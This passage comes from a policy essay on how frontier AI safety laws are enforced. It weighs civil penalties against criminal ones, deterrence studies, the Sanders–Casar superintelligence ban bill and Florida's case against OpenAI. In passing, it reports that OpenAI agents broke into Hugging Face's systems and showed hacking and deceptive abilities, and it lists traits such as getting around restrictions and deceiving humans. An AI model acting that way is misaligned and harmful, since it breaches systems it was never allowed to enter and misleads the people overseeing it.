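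The probability of a penalty may also be low, because attorneys general see so little of what developers do. It may be zero for some conduct. For example, Pho reported that California officials thought the attack on Hugging Face fell outside SB 53's reporting duty.

### How many violations?

The result changes if the early release counts as more than one violation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls it "legally unclear" what counts as a violation of a developer's own framework under SB 53. If a court counted each of the 30 days during which the developer sold an untested model, the maximum penalty would be $30 million. If the framework listed 100 separate tests and the court counted each one, the maximum would be $100 million, equal to the gain. If the developer had a 25 percent chance of having to pay, it would take 400 violations for the expected penalty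 to equal the gain.

The maximum penalty in the Facebook case depended heavily on how violations were counted. A court could have imposed up to $42,530 per violation, so the $5 billion fine equaled the maximum for about 118,000 violations. Counting one violation for each of Facebook's more than 185 million daily users in the United States and Canada would have raised the maximum to almost $8 trillion, which no court would have ordered. Facebook could therefore learn very little from the amount per violation about what it might have to pay.

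At $2,500 per violation, penalties under California's Unfair Competition Law would reach $100 million only after 40,000 violations. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) contrasts the $2,500 figure with the European maximum and recommends penalties in proportion to "the scope and scale of violations". Legislatures can also avoid uncertainty about how to count violations by specifying the unit, as New York and Illinois did with their daily penalties for missing disclosure statements.

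### Late parents in Haifa

*A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, found that a small penalty can increase the behaviour it is meant to deter, although in theory it should still deter a little. The paper reports a field experiment at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Parents had to collect their children by 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay behind if they were late. For the first four weeks the researchers only counted the late parents. Six of the centres then introduced a charge of 10 shekels, less than $3, for each child whose parents were more than ten minutes late, and the other four made no change.

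At the centres with the charge, the number of late parents rose for several weeks and settled at about twice its previous level. There was no similar rise at the other four. The centres removed the charge after twelve weeks, but parents kept coming late just as often.

One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the teacher waiting, and the fine turned her extra time into a service they could buy. Another is that they had not known what would happen if they were often late, and then learned that it was nothing serious. Both explanations could apply to a frontier developer. Companies published safety frameworks voluntarily before any state required them, so a small fine for breaking one could weaken a commitment that had rested on reputation. A company that feared a confrontation with the state might also worry less after watching a competitor settle for $1 million.

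The experiment is weak evidence about companies, though. It involved individual parents in one city, and the charge was tiny compared with the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels. The centres added it to the monthly bill, whereas an attorney general sues in public and accuses the company of breaking the law. Gneezy and Rustichini also did not test a large charge, which might well have made parents arrive on time.

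### Inspections and punishment

Researchers can count only the corporate violations that somebody detects, and stricter enforcement may both reduce offending and uncover more of it. Natalie Schell-Busey, Sally Simpson and colleagues combined the results of dozens of studies in *What Works? A Systematic Review of Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2016). They found that single measures, including new laws and punishment, had modest effects or none. Regular inspections seemed more promising when regulators also cooperated with companies or taught them how to comply, and combinations of measures worked best.

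Some of the best evidence on inspections comes from California, where the workplace safety agency randomly chose some workplaces to inspect. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared these with similar workplaces that the agency had not chosen. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), they reported 9.4 percent fewer injuries at the inspected workplaces.

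Punishment still seems to matter as part of an inspection. In 2016, Emile Tompa and colleagues reviewed research on workplace safety enforcement. They found strong evidence that inspections reduced injuries when they led to penalties, and moderate evidence that inspections without penalties had no effect. Many of these penalties were only a few thousand dollars, so their effect is hard to explain with Becker's model if managers simply compare costs. Plausibly, an inspector who finds a fault draws managers' attention to it, and the penalty shows that the inspector is serious.

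This moderately supports low penalties, but none of the three frontier laws gives an official the power to visit a developer and check its tests. Illinois's yearly audits come closest. AI testing is also harder to inspect than a factory, where a missing machine guard is easy to see and cheap to replace. If the workplace findings apply to AI at all, a state would probably gain more from sending qualified inspectors than from raising the maximum penalty to $10 million and waiting for a scandal.

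### What else a company can lose

Defenders of civil enforcement can reply that the penalty is only part of what a lawsuit costs, and that an injunction can cost much more. In the illustration, a court order that delayed the release by a month would cancel the $100 million gain, whatever the maximum penalty was. But an attorney general has to seek such an order under another statute. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a federal law should go further by letting agencies set and enforce safety standards.

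A lawsuit also exposes documents and makes executives answer questions under oath. When Meta's shareholders sued its directors over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, the shareholders' lawyers questioned 27 witnesses before trial, including Zuckerberg, according to PPC Land's *Meta settles shareholder lawsuit for $190 million over privacy failures*. But companies can often prevent wider disclosure by settling. The directors settled after one day of testimony, so Zuckerberg did not have to testify at the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta's $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026). Slaughter had similarly complained that the FTC's settlement left the public uninformed.

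Customers and investors may also punish a company. TheZvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, hoped the bill's disclosure rules would push companies to do better by letting everyone compare their safety work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* says that investors and businesses that build on a model can use public assessments of its developer's framework to judge their own risks.

Studies of share prices suggest that how much a company loses from a damaged reputation depends on whom it harmed. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin estimated that companies caught misreporting their finances lost more than seven times as much from damaged reputations as from legal penalties. But in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005), Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly found that polluters' market losses were about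 the same size as their legal penalties, with no sign of a reputational loss. Misreporting hurts investors, who can demand better terms next time, while pollution mostly hurts people who do no business with the company.

A developer that skips a biological weapons test is more like the polluter. Its customers get the model sooner, and the risk falls mainly on strangers. Even Facebook, whose own users were the victims, lost few of them. On the day of the settlement, it reported more than 2.7 billion monthly users across its apps, slightly more than before.

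The last reply is that other laws provide larger penalties for the same conduct. Bonta's suit depends on such laws, and a developer that operates in Europe faces the 3 percent maximum. A catastrophe would also bring injury claims far larger than any penalty in a frontier law. This is a good answer to the claim that developers risk only $1 million, but it implies that most of the deterrence comes from outside the frontier laws.

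### What criminal law would add

A criminal conviction would not by itself make the penalty large enough. If a court convicted the developer in the illustration and fined it $1 million, the developer would still keep $99 million. Legislators could set a larger criminal fine, but they could also set a larger civil penalty. Federal criminal law already lets courts fine an offender twice its gain, and a civil statute could use the same formula.

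Criminal law differs from civil penalties mainly in that it can send individuals to prison. An executive who approves releasing a model early may earn a bonus or see their shares rise, while the company, and ultimately its other shareholders, pay any civil penalty. The risk of prison falls on the executive personally, because neither the company nor an insurer can serve the sentence.

The dispute over Facebook's settlement may show that executives see the difference. According to the Benton Institute's *Facebook paid billions extra to the FTC to spare Zuckerberg*, two groups of shareholders alleged that the board had paid the FTC billions of dollars extra so that the agency would not sue Zuckerberg personally. If that is true, avoiding a civil suit against him was worth billions to the company he controlled. But the case ended before the judge could rule on the allegation.

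The outcome also shows how civil liability can leave individuals paying nothing themselves. The shareholders had sought at least $7 billion. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the directors denied wrongdoing and settled for $190 million, all of which came from an insurance policy and went back to the company. A Delaware court approved the deal in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026).

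Legislators could hold executives personally responsible without creating a crime. Chopra cited earlier cases in which the FTC had obtained civil penalties from officers of companies that violated its orders. He wanted the agency to charge executives who had taken part in a violation or negligently ignored one. He complained that it routinely did this at small firms but had released Facebook's executives from all such claims. The frontier laws' main penalties apply only to developers. A legislature could extend them to the responsible officer and forbid the company to reimburse that officer, which would have some of the effect of a criminal sanction.

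A conviction also carries a stigma that a civil penalty lacks. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice in 2002, and the Supreme Court overturned the conviction too late to save it. Andersen may have been unusual, because an auditor's business depends on trust and a convicted firm could not audit public companies. Gabriel Markoff's *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2013) found no publicly traded company that had failed because of a conviction between 2001 and 2010. Stigma probably affects individuals more than companies, because individuals can lose their careers as well as their freedom.

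### Proving what one executive knew

The closest precedent for criminal liability based on a certificate is the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' financial reports. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report commits a federal crime. One of the first to face this charge was Richard Scrushy, the former chief executive of the hospital company HealthSouth. A jury acquitted him on every count in 2005, although five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in an accounting fraud and testified that he knew about it.

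Four years later, a judge in a shareholders' civil suit held Scrushy responsible for the same fraud and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion. The civil standard of proof allowed the court to hold him liable even though prosecutors had failed to convict him with five insiders as witnesses.

A frontier case could be even harder because there are no agreed rules for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. Chopra observed that Sarbanes–Oxley certificates are tied to a measurable benchmark, because accountants have agreed rules for financial reports. In a large company, several teams may also each know part of what went wrong, and the executive who signs may have seen only a summary.

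When a crime requires knowledge, executives can also have a reason to avoid learning the relevant facts. They may ask fewer questions, keep worries out of emails or have someone more junior sign in their place. Drafters can reduce this problem by making the signer describe the checks they carried out, as SB 1047 did from June 2024.

The threat of prison could also make executives too cautious. An executive who could be imprisoned for a wrong decision, but receives only a small part of the benefit from a useful model, may delay releases that most people would want. Some delay may be worthwhile if the model could cause a catastrophe, since the developer wouldn't bear all of that harm either. The risk of over-caution is greatest if executives can be prosecuted for poor judgement about safety. It is much smaller if they can be prosecuted only for knowingly lying about facts, such as whether the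 company ran a test, because an honest executive can avoid liability by checking before signing.

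## Proposals that keep criminal penalties

No state makes violating its frontier AI law a crime, but at least two federal proposals would create criminal penalties. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published the first in 2024, and two members of Congress introduced the second in September 2026. Both would control which AI systems companies may build, whereas the state laws mainly require companies to disclose information.

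### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It would restrict several overlapping groups of AI systems:

- **Superintelligence.** No one could develop or deploy it. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports two definitions from the bill text: a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.
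- **Systems with a "precursor" trait.** No one could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one of six listed traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). One is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving humans, and modifying one's own functions.
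- **Advanced AI.** Companies would have to stop work at once on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. They could resume when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and had written safety rules. They would then need a charter from the department, and its approval before they deployed a system.

Violators of Sanders's bill could face up to 20 years in prison "in some cases", according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Ganglani (2026) writes in *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that the maximum sanction for companies is dissolution by a court, and that researchers as well as executives could in principle go to prison. By contrast, the main penalties in the state laws apply only to developers, so no individual has to pay them.

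Reason reports that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. The mental state required is therefore also lower than for perjury, the crime in the early drafts of SB 1047. In criminal law, recklessness usually means knowing about a substantial risk and ignoring it without a good reason.

Suppose a company's tests suggest that its new coding model may be able to hack into protected computers. The head of research reads the results, orders no further tests and continues the training run. If the model turns out to have that ability, a prosecutor could argue that the head of research was reckless. Under SB 1047's perjury clause, they could have been prosecuted only if they had signed a false certificate. An engineer who had no reason to suspect the problem should have a defence under either bill.

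Sanders and Casar narrowed one definition before introducing the bill. Their earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, while the introduced text requires the system to exceed it. The change excludes systems that only match human performance, unless they meet the other definition or have a precursor trait.

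Some people who might face prosecution under the bill support it. They include Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who said that the "most likely outcome" of current development was an existential catastrophe.

Other people who want AI regulation think the bill goes too far. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who in 2023 urged the Senate to create an AI agency, was open to a temporary pause, even one lasting several years. But Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposed a permanent ban that only one country would adopt. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that he preferred "a more measured approach". Both criticisms are about the ban itself, so replacing the prison terms with civil penalties would not have answered them.

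The bill has not become law and is unlikely to. Republicans control Congress, and the bill will lapse if it has not passed by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Casar now wants a "skinny bill" for the next Congress, aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI. He thinks some Republicans might support it.

### Would the bill criminalise existing AI?

Reason argues that the bill would outlaw current models, and its main evidence is the sponsors' press release. The sponsors wrote that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers, and both abilities are on the list of precursor traits.

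The research trait is the harder of the two to apply. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Reason accepts that it is debatable whether this is "greatly" accelerating research, but argues that today's models clearly "automate" it. A defendant could reply that carrying out some research tasks does not automate "the process" of research as a whole. Courts sometimes resolve serious ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and they give a press release little weight.

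The hacking and deception traits are easier to apply. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July plainly had both, so the objection is right about the most capable models, even if a court read the research trait narrowly.

Because the bill covers possession, a company could not comply just by cancelling its next training run. Congress cannot constitutionally punish people for building a model before the law took effect, but it can punish them for keeping it afterwards. A developer that had published tests of its model's hacking ability would find it hard to claim it did not know about that ability. The bill also forbids funding such a system, so investors would have to be careful.

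Ganglani believes that no current AI meets the bill's definition of superintelligence. Even if that is correct, it answers only part of the objection, because a model can have a precursor trait without being superintelligent. The claim is also hard to check, because the definition refers to "most domains or tasks" and the result would depend on which tasks are chosen.

The sponsors could reply that the bill is meant to stop the most dangerous current work. Casar told reporters that it would not pause all AI systems, and a spam filter or a medical imaging tool would probably have none of the traits. But deception is a broad category, because chatbots much weaker than OpenAI's agents can also mislead a user. If the ban applied to all of them, it would cover far more than frontier systems.

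Reason also objects that the bill would base punishment on what systems could do instead of the harm they have done. That is not unusual in criminal law. Possessing a biological agent for use as a weapon is a federal crime punishable by up to life in prison, even if no one has been harmed. But that offence requires the person to know what they have, and it exempts research for peaceful purposes. A model's ability to accelerate research or deceive people is a matter of degree, and its developer may discover that ability only after training.

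That makes vagueness the strongest part of the objection. The Constitution requires laws to give people fair notice of what they forbid, and courts apply this requirement more strictly to crimes than to civil penalties. Congress could reduce the problem by having the new department specify tests and thresholds. If Congress then made it a crime only to continue with a model that had failed a test, executives would know when they risked prison.

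### The Center for AI Policy's model bill

On 9 April 2024, two months after Wiener introduced SB 1047, the Center for AI Policy announced its Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, a complete model bill that the group hoped a member of Congress would introduce. It would have created a federal agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, to sort AI systems by risk, issue permits for the more dangerous ones and monitor the specialised hardware used to train them. In an emergency, the agency could have ordered developers to stop.

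The group's proposal included both civil and criminal liability. A permit system needs a way to deal with developers that go ahead without permission, and monetary penalties may not be enough if a developer expects to earn more than it would owe. The problem is worse for emergency orders, because a penalty imposed years later cannot undo a catastrophe.

Under the Center for AI Policy's federal proposal, a new agency could have approved a powerful system if the developer showed that it was safe. The other federal proposal, the Sanders and Casar bill, would permanently prohibit superintelligence, however careful its developer was.

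The model bill does not appear to have found a sponsor in Congress, and the Center for AI Policy shut down in 2025 after running short of money. SB 1047, which relied mainly on civil penalties, reached the governor's desk in the same year the model bill appeared. The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of criminal penalties, though, because the model bill would also have created a new agency and needed to pass a divided Congress.

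### Florida's use of general criminal law

Prosecutors can investigate an AI company without an AI safety law. Florida has no frontier AI law, but its attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026. It concerns a shooting that killed two people at Florida State University a year earlier. The suspect had used ChatGPT before the attack.

Under Florida law, anyone who aids or counsels a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it. The prosecutor must normally prove that the helper intended the crime, and it is hard to see how anyone at OpenAI could have intended this shooting. Manslaughter by culpable negligence requires reckless disregard for human life rather than that intent, but the prosecutor would still have to show that this disregard caused the deaths even though the gunman chose to shoot.

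Florida has also brought a civil suit that names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. States can often hold an executive personally responsible for a company's deceptive practices if the executive took part in them, or knew about them and had the power to stop them. Uthmeier can therefore try to hold Altman personally liable without proving a crime, even if the criminal investigation ends without charges. He would have to prove the civil case only by a preponderance of the evidence.

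A frontier AI law could also fill a gap in general criminal law. Homicide offences require a death, so a Florida prosecutor could not use them against a company that skipped a safety test if no one had been hurt. Fraud could apply if the company had lied to get money, but not if it had only been careless.

Tennessee's SB 1493, as introduced in December 2025, would have made it a Class A felony to knowingly train AI to encourage suicide or criminal homicide, according to BillTrack50's *TN SB1493* (2025). The offence also covered training AI to form an emotional relationship with a person or to simulate a human being. A Class A felony in Tennessee carries 15 to 60 years in prison, so the bill as introduced could have punished the maker of a companion chatbot more severely than the Sanders and Casar bill would punish the maker of a superintelligence.

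The bill passed on 30 April 2026, but BillTrack50's summary describes the introduced version, and the legislature may have changed or removed the felony. The proposal still shows that some state legislators are willing to use criminal law against AI developers. It covered a harm that voters can easily picture and applied only to developers who acted knowingly.

### California's bills of December 2026

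California's next attempt at stricter rules began on 7 December 2026, when Senator Josh Becker put forward the Keeping Human Control of AI Act and Senator Jerry McNerney put forward other AI bills. Attorney General Bonta sponsored Becker's bill, which in California means that his office asked a legislator to carry it. Bonta relied on older, general laws when he sued OpenAI in November, and he is now asking the legislature for a law written specifically for AI.

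The penalties in these bills are likely to change. No committee can consider the bills before January 2027, because California's constitution bars committees from acting on a new bill until the 31st day after its introduction. The legislature rewrote the enforcement clauses of SB 1047 and SB 53 late in the session. If legislators added a crime to Becker's bill, county prosecutors would normally bring the cases, and the attorney general would no longer be the only official deciding when to act.

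In the frontier AI laws already enacted, stricter duties have not brought stricter enforcement. New York set a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California did, but the same maximum penalty for a first violation. Illinois added yearly audits but set the same maximum penalties as New York.

### Do bans bring criminal penalties?

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has proposed criminal law to enforce a ban and daily fines to enforce an evaluation requirement, which suggests that the type of duty affects the choice of sanction. U.S. Congress' *Decoupling America’s Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025) would add a ban on Americans advancing AI capabilities in China to the federal criminal code. U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would set up a Department of Energy programme to evaluate advanced AI. LegisLetter's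 *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) gives the fine for violating that act as at least $1 million a day. Congress has passed neither bill.

The Take It Down Act, which Congress passed in 2025, divides its sanctions in a similar way. The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Online platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the FTC enforces that duty with civil penalties.

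This division makes sense. A legislature that bans something wants nobody to do it, but a company that can afford a civil penalty may see it as the price of going ahead. A company that files a report late has usually done what the state wants, but badly, and prison would be out of proportion to most such failures.

The pattern has important exceptions, however:

| Law or proposal | Duty | Heaviest penalty |
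|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Publish, report and follow one's own framework | Civil penalty of $1 million |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 text | Do not deploy a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Civil penalty of $30 million |
| EU AI Act, prohibited practices | Do not use AI for purposes such as social scoring | Fine of €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
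| California Penal Code, section 387 | Report a serious concealed danger and warn employees | Three years in prison |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Do not build superintelligence or its precursors | 20 years in prison |

New York's legislature and the European Union both chose to enforce bans with financial penalties alone. The European Union treated prohibited practices as more serious by setting a higher maximum fine for them than the 3 percent it applies to developers of general-purpose models, but it did not make them crimes.

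California's concealed-danger law is the clearest exception to civil enforcement. It applies to companies and managers who actually know that a product or business practice has a serious hidden danger. They must report the danger to the state's workplace safety agency and warn affected employees within 15 days, or immediately if someone is at imminent risk of death or great bodily harm. A manager who knowingly fails to do this can go to prison. The law covers only dangers that listed agencies regulate, which probably excludes most frontier models, but its deadlines closely resemble SB 53's.

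A frontier law could therefore make it a crime to knowingly conceal a critical safety incident while keeping civil penalties for late or incomplete reports. The prosecutor would have to prove that a particular person knew about the incident and decided to hide it, but not that the model was unsafe or that anyone could have predicted what it did. Such an offence would avoid most of the vagueness in the Sanders and Casar bill, and it would not expose researchers to prosecution for building a capable model.
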